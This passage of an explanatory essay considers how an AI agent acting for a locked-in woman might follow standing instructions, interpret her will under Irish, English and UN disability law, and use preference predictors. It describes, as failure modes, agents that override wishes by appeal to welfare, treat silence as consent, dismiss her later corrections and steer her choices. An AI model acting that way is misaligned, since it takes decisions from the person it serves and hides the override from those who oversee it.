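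A real change of mind can also go unrecorded. While she has capacity, she can overrule her directive with a movement of her eyes. But if she then loses her last means of signalling, doctors who find the document may follow it without knowing she overruled it. An agent that sees its principal contradict her directive should therefore offer to help her revoke it formally. Since the Irish Act counts video as writing, a film of her answering questions about the directive may well be enough.

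### Asking others to ignore a later objection

People who want an earlier instruction to prevail even over a clear later signal can write a self-binding clause, which asks others to ignore what they say in a situation they foresee. Someone with bipolar disorder, for example, might ask doctors to treat her in her next manic episode even if she refuses at the time. She knows from past episodes how the illness distorts her judgement, and she trusts her present view more. Similarly, a locked-in woman who has learned that her evening sedative makes her write angry messages to her brother might ask the agent not to send them.

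The objection is that she may later mean what she says, perhaps because her brother has done something that deserves an angry message. This objection is stronger for a locked-in person than for most psychiatric patients, who can argue with their doctors. If she has only one usable signal and the agent ignores it, she cannot show that the agent has misjudged the situation.

The UN committee's comment can support either side. If people may decide when their directive ends, they could presumably decide that their objection won't end it. But the committee also says that others must respect disabled people's autonomy at all times, including in a crisis. Under the Irish Act, a self-binding clause in a directive would have no force while its author had capacity.

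An agent can meet much of the need by letting its principal commit in advance to a delay. It would hold the message to her brother overnight, read it back to her in the morning and send it if she still wants it sent. Waiting a few hours does little harm unless the matter is urgent. The agent should not accept an advance instruction to keep moving or treating her body while she objects.

### Writing a standing instruction

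A standing instruction for an agent should have a trigger, a permitted action, a limit, an expiry date, someone to consult and a signal that revokes it. The principal can spell the core of the instruction in a few letters and let the agent propose the most cautious value for each part she leaves out. The table compares a good instruction with a bad one.

| | "AC over 25" | "Keep me comfortable" |
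|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The bedroom has been above 25 °C for ten minutes while she is in it | Whenever the agent thinks she is uncomfortable |
| Permitted action | Tell her, then turn on the air conditioning | Anything from moving a pillow to asking for a sedative |
| Limit | Bedroom only, and no cooler than 23 °C | None |
| Expiry | 30 September, then ask her again | None |
| Whom to consult | The carer on duty, if the room is still above 25 °C after an hour | Nobody |
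| Revoking signal | Looking down keeps it off for the day; a confirmed yes to "Drop this rule?" ends it | None |
| Characters she spells | 8 | 17 |
| Questions saved | About 40 in a summer with 40 hot days | Few or none |

At one letter a minute, the good instruction takes her eight minutes to spell. The agent then reads the completed rule aloud and she approves it with two yeses, which brings the total to about nine minutes. If she would otherwise have spelled "hot" on each hot day, which takes three minutes, the rule makes up for that time by the third hot day. The saving is smaller if the agent would otherwise have asked her each time. Two yeses take about 18 seconds at the fastest pace of the German man's eye-movement speller, so the rule would have to spare her 30 such questions to make up for the nine minutes.

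The agent can save her much of the effort of making a rule by suggesting it. After she has agreed to the air conditioning on several hot days, the agent can ask whether to turn it on whenever the room passes 25 °C. She then answers yes twice instead of spelling out the rule, and she recovers that effort on the next hot day. As with any closed question, though, she can accept only what the agent has thought of.

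"Keep me comfortable" takes twice as many letters and has the same fault as not wanting to be a vegetable, because the agent still has to ask or guess what would make her comfortable. An instruction can also be too narrow. "AC at 3pm" takes seven characters and is clear, but the agent would cool the room on cold afternoons and leave her hot in the evenings. A good trigger is something the agent can observe without asking her, and it should be as close as possible to her reason for wanting the action.

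The limit should also protect basic care, as it does in the Irish Act. If an old rule would leave her cold, unwashed or unfed, the agent should check with her before following it, and with a carer if she can't answer. The agent should keep all her rules in one list that carers can read and use when the equipment is off, because a rule stored only in the agent could be lost as easily as a living will.

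Rules need an expiry date because preferences change. If everyday preferences were as stable as those about life-sustaining treatment, about three in ten of her rules could be out of date after two years. Confirming 20 rules once a year, with two yeses each, would take 40 answers, or about six minutes at the fastest pace.

However, she may have lost her channel by the time a rule expires. If the agent then dropped every rule she couldn't renew, she would lose her instructions just when she couldn't replace them. So when she gives a rule, the agent should ask whether to keep following it if she can't renew it. She will probably want the agent to keep running the air conditioning above 25 °C, but she may prefer that it stop sending messages in her name.

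## Reading the principal's will when no clear answer can be got

Standing instructions can't cover everything. Suppose the Italian woman's cousin writes on Monday to ask whether he can visit on Saturday. She has left no rule about visitors, and she has failed Monday's channel test twice. Her agent has to reply without an answer from her.

Lawyers have long disagreed about how to decide for someone in this position. One approach is to act in her best interests, doing whatever would be best for her overall. The other is to follow her will and preferences, doing what she wants as far as anyone can tell. The laws on both sides bind governments, courts, doctors and human supporters, but not AI agents, so they apply to an agent only by analogy. The analogy is useful because the people who wrote and criticised these laws have thought hard about how a well-meaning helper can get someone's wishes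 wrong.

### Slow or unusual communication still counts

A helper has to find out whether she can decide for herself before deciding for her. Section 8 of Ireland's 2015 Act forbids treating people as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed. England and Wales have the same rule, and their official code accepts blinking an eye or squeezing a hand as an answer. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wrote in its general comment that people must be able to get support with decisions even if hardly anyone understands how they communicate. The Italian woman's eye movements count as communication by these standards, and so does the remaining speech that only Harrell's expert interpreters could follow.

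An agent therefore can't guess merely because asking takes a long time. The delay may be a good reason not to ask the principal about the air conditioning, but it isn't evidence that she can't decide about her cousin.

The committee goes further and rejects any test of mental capacity that takes away a person's right to decide. It objects that such tests discriminate against disabled people and assume an assessor can accurately judge what goes on in someone else's mind. The second objection is especially strong for people who are completely locked in, since an assessor has almost nothing to observe.

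### What Article 12 requires

The committee was interpreting Article 12 of the UN disability convention, which governments negotiated between 2002 and 2006. *Article 12 CRPD* (Series and Nilsson, 2018) gives the provision's text and history. Article 12 grants disabled people the same legal capacity as everyone else, meaning the standing to hold rights and act on them. States must provide the support people need to use that capacity. They must also ensure that any measure affecting it respects the person's "rights, will and preferences", is free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, lasts as short a time as possible, and is subject to regular independent review.

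The article does not say whether one person may ever decide for another. According to Series and Nilsson, agreement depended on this ambiguity, because it let governments sign even if they could not imagine abolishing guardianship. In 2014, the committee told states in General Comment No. 1 to replace all substitute decision-making with support. Under paragraph 21, if a person's wishes remain unknown after "significant efforts" to find them out, whoever acts for that person must use the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's best interests.

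In 2018 the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities made its position stricter by correcting "and" to "or" in its list of the features of substitute decision-making. The list has three features: the person loses legal capacity, someone else can appoint the decision-maker, and the decision-maker goes by the person's supposed best interests. Since the correction, any one of them is enough. By that standard even Ireland still has substitute decision-making, since its courts can appoint a representative to decide for someone. Series and Nilsson knew of no state that had abolished it completely by 2018.

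General comments are not binding, and legal scholars dispute this one. Disabled people also disagree about it, and some who have used psychiatric services do not share the committee's view. Disabled people's organisations had a large part in the negotiations, but people with dementia, perhaps the largest group affected in industrialised countries, seem to have had little.

The German man's repeated requests for beer show how the two approaches differ. Suppose a friend brings him a bottle on a day when his channel isn't working. Someone deciding in his best interests would weigh his enjoyment against his health, and might well refuse. Someone interpreting his will would conclude that he almost certainly wants it, and would give the risk to his health only as much weight as he would.

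### The Irish principles and the cousin's visit

Section 8 sets out principles for anyone who intervenes in the life of a person whose capacity is in question. The Irish Statute Book has the full list as enacted, and most of it is easy to apply to the cousin's request.

Taking all practicable steps first means that the agent has someone readjust the equipment, asks a partner to try reading letters aloud, shortens the question to "Cousin on Saturday?" and tests the channel again on Tuesday. It should record what it tried so that a carer can see whether it gave up too soon.

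Nobody may treat her as unable to decide merely because her choice is unwise or likely to be. If the cousin's visits always end in a quarrel but she has always let him come anyway, the agent should expect a yes. It has to judge separately whether a wish is unlikely for her and whether it is bad for her. These are easy to confuse, because a model that has learned what most people sensibly do may rate foolish wishes as unlikely. If a wish is unlikely for her, the agent should ask her to confirm it, because her first yes may be an error. If it seems bad for her, that can also justify checking that she really expressed it, since a mistake would do her more harm. But once she has clearly confirmed it, the agent's opinion of the wish should not count.

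The intervention must also be necessary. Nobody has to accept or refuse the visit on Monday, so the agent can write back that she will answer by Friday, which decides almost nothing for her.

If someone has to decide for her, they must restrict her rights and freedom as little as possible, act in proportion to how significant and urgent the matter is, and keep the intervention short. Accepting a single one-hour visit, which a carer can end early, is a small step. Telling the cousin that he can come every Saturday, or that he should stop writing, would decide much more than his question requires.

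The central principle is that the intervener must give effect to her past and present will and preferences, as far as is practicable and as far as the intervener can reasonably discover them. The intervener must also take into account her beliefs and values, especially those in writing, and anything else she would probably have considered. The agent can use her answers to the cousin's last few requests, but not her eye movements on Monday, when she failed the channel test. Section 8 has no rule for which wishes prevail when her past and present ones conflict.

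The intervener must normally consider the views of anyone the principal has named to be consulted on such matters, and may also consider those of carers, doctors and others concerned for her welfare. The agent should therefore ask her, while she can still answer, whom to consult on each subject, since she may trust her sister about family and a nurse about her skin.

She must also be able to take part as fully as possible, which sometimes means someone else has to pass on her views. *The Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015 in the courts* (Donnelly and Gleeson, 2024) compares two people who may do this in an Irish court. An independent advocate presents the person's own views. A guardian ad litem also presents them but adds an opinion about the person's best interests, which may override them. If a doctor asks the agent whether she would accept a new ventilator mask, it should act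 more like the advocate. It should report what she has said, keep that separate from what it infers, and offer advice only if the doctor wants it.

Anyone intervening for a person who lacks capacity must consider how likely she is to recover it and whether the matter can wait until then. An intermittent channel is a strong reason to wait. If the woman's channel failed at random and as often as the German man's, which failed on 28 of 135 days, the chance of it failing every day from Tuesday to Friday would be about one in 540. Bad days may come in runs, which would raise that chance, but she will very probably be able to answer before Saturday.

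Finally, the intervener must seek only the information they reasonably need, use it for nothing else, keep it secure and dispose of it afterwards. To predict her answer about a single visit, an agent with access to her mail needs only the last few requests, not 20 years of letters between the cousins. This principle will sometimes make the agent's prediction less accurate.

If she still can't answer by Friday, the agent has to interpret the evidence it has. If she welcomed the cousin the last three times he came, it can agree to a short visit, tell him that she hasn't been able to confirm it, and ask a carer to watch for signs that she wants him to leave.

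### Best interests in England and Wales

Irish law still considers welfare, since the intervener must also act for the person's benefit. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, puts welfare first. *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (Levitt, 2025), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, describes the Act as a framework for deciding on behalf of adults who can't decide for themselves. Whoever decides must choose what is in the person's best interests.

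They must also consider the person's past and present wishes, beliefs and values, so the list of factors is much the same as in Ireland. But in England they weigh those wishes against everything else, while in Ireland they must give effect to them as far as is practicable. The two laws often lead to the same answer, but they can give different answers over things like the beer, when somebody's wishes are clear and other people think that following them would do harm.

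The Irish version is the better model for an agent because an agent that has to follow the principal's will must at least point to something she said or did. If it could weigh her welfare against her wishes instead, it could justify almost any override by giving welfare a little more weight, and a principal who can barely object is unlikely to expose this.

Reform of the English system has been delayed for years. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated* notes that the main code of practice has not changed since 2007, and that a draft replacement went out for consultation in 2022 but has not progressed since. In 2019 Parliament passed the Liberty Protection Safeguards, a new scheme for people whose care amounts to confinement. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, no government has brought it into force, and in October 2025 ministers announced another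 consultation for the first half of 2026.

Under a 2014 UK decision, people who lacked the capacity to choose where they lived were entitled to formal safeguards if they were under continuous supervision and not free to leave, even if they seemed happy. The UK Supreme Court overruled that decision in June 2026, in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*. It held that people can consent to such arrangements through their wishes and feelings, as long as they understand their situation well enough to show whether they are happy with it. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to the definition of deprivation of liberty* (2026) confirmed that the new approach applied at once across the UK. By November, Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Post- AGNI case tracker* (2026) listed a growing number of judgments that applied it, most of which depended on the facts of the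 individual case.

The court also limited what anyone can infer from silence (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026, *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*). A lack of objection counts as tacit consent only if the person had a "realistic opportunity" to object. It may carry less weight if the person is taking sedatives that can suppress objections. Nobody should infer consent if there is serious doubt about the person's attitude. An agent can adopt all three conditions. The Italian woman has no realistic opportunity to object when no partner is with her, and after her evening sedative her silence is weak evidence of consent even when one is.

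Another part of the judgment would be a bad model for an agent. The court reasoned that catatonic patients who can express no view are not being deprived of their liberty, partly because nobody can be acting against their will. A completely locked-in person can look much the same to someone at the bedside, yet may have a strong will that nobody can detect. An agent that reasoned this way would conclude that it never went against the wishes of the people least able to protest.

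The charities Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society, which intervened in the case, called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation" in a statement carried by Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. They fear that abuse will go unnoticed once people who seem content lose their independent checks. The judges answered that other laws protect these people, and that it would be disrespectful to ignore everyone's expressed feelings because some people's are hard to read. An agent should take signs of contentment seriously, but keep checking even after it concludes that its principal is satisfied.

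### How interpretation changes what people want

Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, argues that the best interpretation of someone's will isn't simply the most accurate one, because interpreting people can change what they want. In one of the article's examples, a man asks his friend what he wants to eat, and the friend isn't sure. The man remarks that they haven't had fish for a long time, and the friend, who until then had just wanted something to eat, decides that fish would be perfect. Skowron rejects the idea that the friend had wanted fish all along without knowing it, because this gives the questioner credit for finding a wish that the friend in fact formed himself, in response to what he heard.

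This kind of influence can be good or bad. A helper who mentions options the person didn't know about gives them more to choose from. A controlling carer may ask "are you really sure?" whenever the person does something independent, but never when they do something that makes them more dependent. After enough of this, the person may stop wanting independence, and the carer can then accurately report that they don't want it. If accuracy were the only standard, the carer would have done nothing wrong, so Skowron concludes that we must also judge how interpreters work and how their work affects the person.

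The standards for that judgement come from the rights in the disability convention. An interpreter may presume, for example, that someone wants the chance of paid work, but must let them reject the presumption. Ordinary conversation depends on presumptions too. When Steve is out shopping with Janet and says he wants to go home, she presumes he means their house, until he explains that he is tired of London and wants to go back to Scotland. If Steve could spell only one letter a minute, "Scotland" would take him eight minutes, and an agent acting on Janet's presumption might call a taxi to their house before he finished.

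Skowron's examples are invented, so they show that interpretation can change what people want, but not how often it does. Someone could also accept them all and still think accuracy matters most. But when a principal can barely correct the agent, its accuracy is hard to measure, because it seldom learns that it has misread her. This is a practical reason to judge the process as well, since anyone with access to the agent's records can check what it asked, what it offered and what chance she had to say no.

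An agent might respond to "hot" by offering the air conditioning, a fan or a lighter blanket. The woman wants the window open, but she picks the fan as the next best option. The agent has interpreted her accurately, since she does prefer the fan to the other two and would pick it again tomorrow. By the end of the summer, it has recorded her choosing the fan dozens of times and always offers it first. She may have stopped thinking of the window as something she can ask for.

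The same three options could also have helped her. If the fan was new and nobody had told her about it, the agent gave her a choice she didn't know she had. Telling these cases apart requires knowing why the agent chose those options and whether she could reject them all. The agent should therefore include "something else" in every list and record where the options came from. It should also record only that she chose the fan over the air conditioning and the blanket, because it hasn't learned whether she likes the fan.

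Even then, rejecting a whole list is difficult on an unreliable channel. Suppose the agent reads out the three options one by one and takes a single yes as her choice. If she wants none of them, and each of her answers has an independent 86.6 per cent chance of arriving correctly, all three noes will arrive only 65 per cent of the time. In the other 35 per cent, the agent will record a wish that she doesn't have. Asking for a second yes before accepting an option reduces this error rate to about 5 per cent.

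### Objections to the committee's position

The standard of best interpretation assumes that there is something to interpret. In a 2016 article that Skowron quotes, Donnelly objected that the standard ignores the fact that "there are things that we do not, and cannot, know". Someone with a profound impairment from birth may never have expressed a view on anything like the question at hand. Defenders of the committee reply that a supporter can still form some understanding of the person's values and beliefs. The Canadian organisation that suggested the standard to the committee claimed more modestly that will and preferences are sometimes uncertain, but that some interpretations are always better than others.

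The modest claim is easier to defend, but the best available interpretation may still be a poor one. If an agent knows nothing relevant about its principal, it can only guess what most people would want, and presenting that guess as her will would be misleading. Most locked-in people spoke for decades before their stroke or illness, so the agent usually has plenty of evidence about what they would want. The objection is stronger for people with profound lifelong impairments, and it also applies to anyone who faces a question unlike any they have discussed before. In such cases the agent should say that it is relying on what most people want, and leave anything important to a person with the authority to decide.

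Critics worry that helpers may pass off their own wishes as the person's. Ward warned in 2011 of a supporter's views "masquerading as the supported decision of the adult". Series argued in 2015 that claiming to know someone's true will better than they do is not obviously a better reason to coerce them than their best interests. With a best-interests decision, it is at least clear that someone else is deciding.

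The committee requires safeguards against undue influence, which it defines as influence in a relationship that shows signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation. Third parties must be able to challenge a supporter who departs from the person's wishes, and the person must be free to end the arrangement at any time. The committee adds that protecting people must not take away their right to take risks and make mistakes.

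These safeguards might well catch a bullying relative, but they would probably miss the agent with three options, which has neither threatened nor deceived anyone. They also rely partly on the person's ability to complain or leave, which the Italian woman can do only with great effort. She therefore needs someone else to read the agent's records and challenge its interpretations. That person should not profit from what the agent does. If Article 12's ban on conflicts of interest is the model, the agent's maker should not profit either, which would rule out an agent whose maker earned a commission on everything it ordered for her.

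The hardest cases are those in which a person's will and preferences conflict. Szmukler uses "will" for someone's deeply held and fairly stable values, and "preferences" for what they express at the moment. A supporter could then set aside a passing preference for the sake of a lasting value. Skowron sees no harm in this when the person settles the conflict themselves, as when someone who loses control after drinking decides not to go for a beer, but finds it misleading when somebody else settles it. Skowron describes Gary, a man with a severe learning disability who enjoys his life and is terrified of hospitals. He probably has pneumonia, which only a hospital can treat, and he may be unable to choose between his wish to live and his wish to stay away. Someone may have to choose for him, and they should admit that the choice is theirs rather than claim to have discovered what Gary authentically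 wants.

Skowron would let an interpreter put a person's rights ahead of their expressed wishes only when support without coercion has a realistic chance of changing the person's mind, or when there is genuine doubt about what they mean. For example, Iris, who has recurrent depression, tells a crisis team that she wants to die. She has had this wish before and has usually acted to overcome it, so the team should try to persuade her to accept help.

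An unreliable channel leaves some doubt about every answer, so the condition about doubt is easy to meet, and an agent could use it to set aside any wish it disliked. The agent should therefore treat doubt as a reason to ask again, and accept the result. Suppose the woman has long said she wants to keep the movement in her neck, but today she answers no to physiotherapy. The agent can remind her of what she said and repeat the question. If she confirms her refusal, the physiotherapist should go home. If the channel then fails and a decision about her treatment can't wait, the agent should pass on everything it knows about her wishes to whoever has the authority to decide, and record the decision as theirs.

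## Predicting what the principal would choose

If the Italian woman still can't answer by Friday, her agent has to predict what she would say about her cousin's visit. Hospitals have long asked relatives for predictions like this. When American patients can't decide about treatment and haven't named anyone to decide for them, most states let a close relative decide. This person, called a surrogate, should make the choice the patient would have made. Researchers have tested how often surrogates predict patients' choices correctly, and some have built software to predict them more accurately.

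### How well relatives predict

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies in which researchers presented imaginary scenarios to patients, asked which treatments they would want, and separately asked their surrogates to predict the answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma, on a breathing machine and unlikely to wake, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stops. The studies used 151 scenarios and included 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Across 19,526 paired answers, the surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time.

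According to *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022), random guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. A harder test is to compare surrogates with someone who always guesses what most people want. Shalowitz and colleagues wrote a simple rule for this, based on American opinion surveys. It predicts that patients will want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1 per cent chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. On the scenarios where they could apply the rule, it was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent. Both figures are above 68 per cent, probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest. The surrogates' knowledge of the patient gave them no advantage over a rule that uses only the prognosis.

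The usual remedies did not help. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those assigned by law, and those who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand were no more accurate than those who hadn't. In several studies, doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

All these scenarios were hypothetical, and more than 90 per cent concerned treatment to keep the patient alive. Surrogates may do even worse with real decisions, when they are frightened and short of time. They may do better with everyday choices, since the Italian woman's sister has probably seen her react to the cousin many times but has never seen her choose whether to be resuscitated.

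The rule would also be bad for some locked-in people. Someone who is completely locked in, with no prospect of communicating again, can still reason and remember, but the rule would predict that she would refuse to be kept alive. That prediction would be based on polls of healthy people, who said they would not want such a life but who tend to underrate life with paralysis.

### What software adds

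In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) trained three models to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped, using data from 1,811 people in a Swiss survey of older adults. The first model used only demographic facts such as age and sex, the second used information a hospital would probably have on file, and the third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners, and accuracy reached 70.6 per cent on people the researchers had excluded from training. *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, an episode of the podcast Code & Cure, puts the partners' accuracy at around 58 per cent and mentions that a fair number of partners answered "I don't know".

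However, 65.2 per cent of 1,469 respondents in that survey wanted resuscitation (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023, *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*). A program that always predicted yes would therefore be right about 65 per cent of the time, and the best model is right about only five or six more people in every hundred.

Many of the answers it learned to predict also came from people who overestimated survival after resuscitation. Fewer than 8 per cent of 70-year-olds in Switzerland survive resuscitation outside a hospital, but only 9.3 per cent of respondents chose the lowest range on offer, 0 to 25 per cent. Respondents who chose that range were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation. A model trained on such answers will predict what people say when they are misinformed, which may not be what they would want if they knew the odds.

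Predictions can also fail when applied to a different group. In the French survey of locked-in people, 58 per cent did not want resuscitation, so always predicting that they wanted it would have been right for at most 42 per cent of them.

A different approach is to train the software on one person's own answers. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from NUS Medicine, describes a Singapore project in which people work through invented medical scenarios. The system uses their choices to estimate how much they care about long life, comfort, independence and not burdening others, and how these priorities shift between situations. It then applies these estimates to a new case and shows which values led to its suggestion. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) describes an early prototype that agreed with its users 86.7 per cent of the time. But *Speaking for patients who cannot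 speak for themselves*, from Asia Research News, reports that in about 12 per cent of cases the agent opposed a user's first choice and the user then accepted its reasoning. If the agreement score counts those cases, it partly measures persuasion rather than prediction.

Suppose an agent trained in this way is right 80 per cent of the time in a test with only 12 patients, each paired with a surrogate. A test this small can show that the method is worth pursuing, and could reveal a very large gap between agent and surrogate, but it can't give a precise figure. If the agent's accuracy typically varied by 15 points from one patient to another, its true average could be from about 70 to 90 per cent. The group may also include nobody with unusual views. If the agent failed badly for one person in ten, there would be a 28 per cent chance that the test included no such person.

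This kind of training need not take many answers. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng found that GPT-4 predicted 53 per cent of choices correctly after seeing five sample answers and 64 per cent after ten, with little improvement after that. Accuracy also depends on the method. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models 20 examples of how a person would allocate donor kidneys, and the models hardly got better at predicting that person's other choices. A small statistical model fitted to the same 20 examples was right 82 per cent of the time. At nine seconds an answer, the fastest pace of the German man's eye-movement speller, 20 yes/no answers take three minutes plus the time to listen to the questions, which someone whose channel is failing could manage.

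The best recent evidence on everyday choices comes from agents that operate a phone. In *iPrefBench* (2026), the strongest agent, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6 per cent of the required actions but made only 69.4 per cent of the decisions that depended on the particular user correctly. Agents did worse on those decisions when the user's current wishes conflicted with the user's past preferences.

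More information about a person helps predict their choices only up to a point. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) studied 317 consumers of home improvements such as windows and doors, and built a model, or digital twin, of each person whom software had interviewed. Twins built from interviews predicted people's reactions to advertisements better than twins built from demographic facts, but longer and deeper interviews made them no more accurate. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reconstructed earlier studies and found that twins can reproduce the results of a whole experiment while providing little information about any one participant. An agent acts for one person, so accurate results for groups give little assurance that a twin can predict what that person would choose.

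### The dispute over personalised predictors

Critics of the early predictors objected that decisions about a patient should rest on the patient's own values, not on what people of the same age and sex tend to want. In reply, a group of ethicists proposed training a language model on the patient's own emails, posts and records, so that its answers would reflect that individual. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends their proposal.

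Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that a model trained on a patient's writings to predict their choices is either unnecessary or unhelpful. If the writings contain statements that bear on the decision, the family and doctors can read them, and nobody needs the model. Reading is also better, because training discards when the patient said something, to whom, and whether it was a joke. If the writings contain nothing relevant, the model falls back on patterns from its general training data, and its output may still sound like the patient. Someone who sees only the output can't tell whether it is based on anything the patient said about the decision.

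In Marchegiani's example, a car crash has left Alice unconscious, and she will be completely paralysed if she survives. In one version of the case, she spent most of her life in a church that considers withdrawing life support a sin, and she often wrote in support of that view. Recently she confided doubts to a friend, while telling her family what they expected to hear. The model is likely to repeat the view she expressed most often. Marchegiani would instead have software search Alice's messages and return her own words for and against treatment, with dates and sources, for her family and doctors to weigh. Marchegiani acknowledges that this exposes private conversations and may leave the family with quotations on both sides and no answer.

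Earp and colleagues think critics should compare the predictor with surrogates, who are often wrong, rather than with a certainty that nobody can offer. Some patients also have no surrogate. They would use the predictor alongside relatives and doctors. Its output could also include reasons that people can check, such as an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. Earp and colleagues accept that only experiments can settle how accurate a predictor would be, and they have not yet finished and formally tested their own detailed prototype.

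The email example supports Marchegiani at least as much, since the family could read the email themselves. But the dilemma is too simple, because evidence comes in degrees. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether the Italian woman would accept a new ventilator mask. She may never have written about masks, but she may have complained for years about scarves, goggles and hats. No single remark would settle the question, and a relative might not know what to conclude from 60 of them. A good predictor could in principle combine many such weak clues. There is little sign so far that existing predictors do this well, given how little the longer consumer interviews added.

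Marchegiani reports an objection from Annoni, who thinks that using even a perfectly accurate predictor would not respect the patient's autonomy, because the patient must have expressed the preference through an act of self-determination, such as signing a directive. If the agent accepts the cousin's visit and the woman would have accepted it too, she gets what she wanted without having made the decision.

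This objection matters less for a patient in a coma, who can't perform any such act, so someone else has to choose on some basis. *Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that the whole debate neglects setting, timing and relationships. Setting changes the argument here because a locked-in woman can still decide, given time. If the agent acts on a prediction when it could have waited for her answer, it takes away a decision she was able to make.

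### Ranking her options or answering for her

An agent can use a prediction to answer for its principal, or to choose which options to offer her first. Suppose the woman spells "hot" and there are six things she might want. The agent reads them out one at a time, nine seconds each, until she says yes. If the order is random, she listens to 3.5 options on average, which takes about 32 seconds. Suppose instead that the agent reads its prediction first and is right 70 per cent of the time. When it is wrong, the right option is equally likely to be in any of the other five places. She then listens to 1.9 options on average, which takes about 17 seconds.

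When the prediction is wrong, she waits about 36 seconds, only four or five seconds longer than if the agent had made no prediction. If the agent had acted on its prediction without asking, she would have saved 17 seconds on average, but three times in ten she would have got something she didn't want and had to object and spell out what she did want. So a predictor far too unreliable to answer for her can still save her nearly half the time she spends choosing.

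*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI twins that meet people on their owners' behalf and predict what their owners would think of those people. The twins' judgements did not match their owners', and making the twins sound like their owners lowered their accuracy. The paper recommends treating a twin's opinion as a hint that the owner should check by meeting the person.

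Because the locked-in woman can answer, the agent can also test its predictions. Earp and colleagues explain that nobody can fully check a prediction about a patient who has lost capacity, because the patient can't confirm it and may die or recover with different views. On a day when the woman's channel works, the agent can write down its prediction, ask her, and compare. After 50 questions it would know its accuracy to within about 13 percentage points, though errors in the channel would make it look somewhat less accurate than it is.

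The principal can also make a prediction her own decision by approving it in advance. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a predictor could fill in a draft advance directive, which the person then approves or edits while still able to. Similarly, an agent could ask her on a good day, "If your cousin wants to come on a Saturday, shall I say yes?" If she agrees, the agent can accept his next Saturday request because she told it to.

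Sometimes she will still be unable to answer when a decision can't wait. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people state in advance whether they would then want a surrogate or a predictor to decide. Asking her directly is worthwhile because patients and relatives disagree about this. Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Of these, 21 supported using predictors if they improved accuracy, while the other five would not use one because they had gone by the patient's best interests instead. But a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made.

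### How a prediction confirms itself

Suppose the agent has ten real answers from warm evenings, seven for the fan and three for an open window. It starts turning on the fan without asking. Over the next 40 warm evenings the woman never objects, because no partner is with her at that hour. If the agent records each of those evenings as a choice of the fan, it will count 47 choices of the fan out of 50, and its estimate of the chance that she wants the fan will rise from 70 to 94 per cent, even though she has told it nothing new. If her wishes haven't changed, she wanted the window open on about 12 of the 40 evenings.

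The false confidence does most harm when she finally gets a chance to correct the agent, because the less she has been able to object, the less it believes her when she does. One evening a partner is there, the agent asks whether she would like the window open, and she answers yes. If her answers arrive correctly 86.6 per cent of the time, that yes would have made the agent about 73 per cent sure at the start of the summer that she wanted it open. Now it makes the agent only 29 per cent sure, so the agent will probably dismiss her answer as an error.

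If the agent always offers the fan first, asking more often will not fully solve this, because it will receive some of her noes as yeses and count them as further evidence that she wants the fan. Current systems already tend to favour past preferences. When researchers gave the AI twins their owners' earlier ratings, the twins stuck closely to those ratings, and the phone agents had trouble when a user's wishes had changed.

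The person may also change to fit the prediction. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, points out that a system rewarded only for accuracy can improve its score by making people easier to predict. Sharadin cites research on users who moved to more extreme videos after getting recommendations based on milder ones, but acknowledges that the cause is an open question. The argument applies to an agent that assists someone for years and keeps learning from her responses, but not to a model trained once on an old survey and never updated, because that model can't learn from its effect on people.

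Even without such a reward, the agent's wording can influence the principal. One participant in the Singapore study said the agent gave her "words to describe what I'm feeling". Choo, one of the researchers, worried that people might adopt the agent's position along with its phrasing. Some participants who changed their minds may simply have heard a good argument. But a principal who can spell only a letter a minute depends far more on other people's words than the participants did, and has less chance to argue back.

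To avoid confirming its own guesses, the agent should count only answers she gave while the channel was working as evidence of her wishes, and keep a separate list of things it did unasked. It should record each prediction before asking, sometimes change the order of the options, and occasionally ask even when it already feels sure. If it scheduled questions for four of the 40 warm evenings, when a partner was there, they would take her about 36 seconds in total over the summer. There would be a 76 per cent chance that she wanted the window on at least one of those evenings.

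## Deciding whether to act, ask or wait

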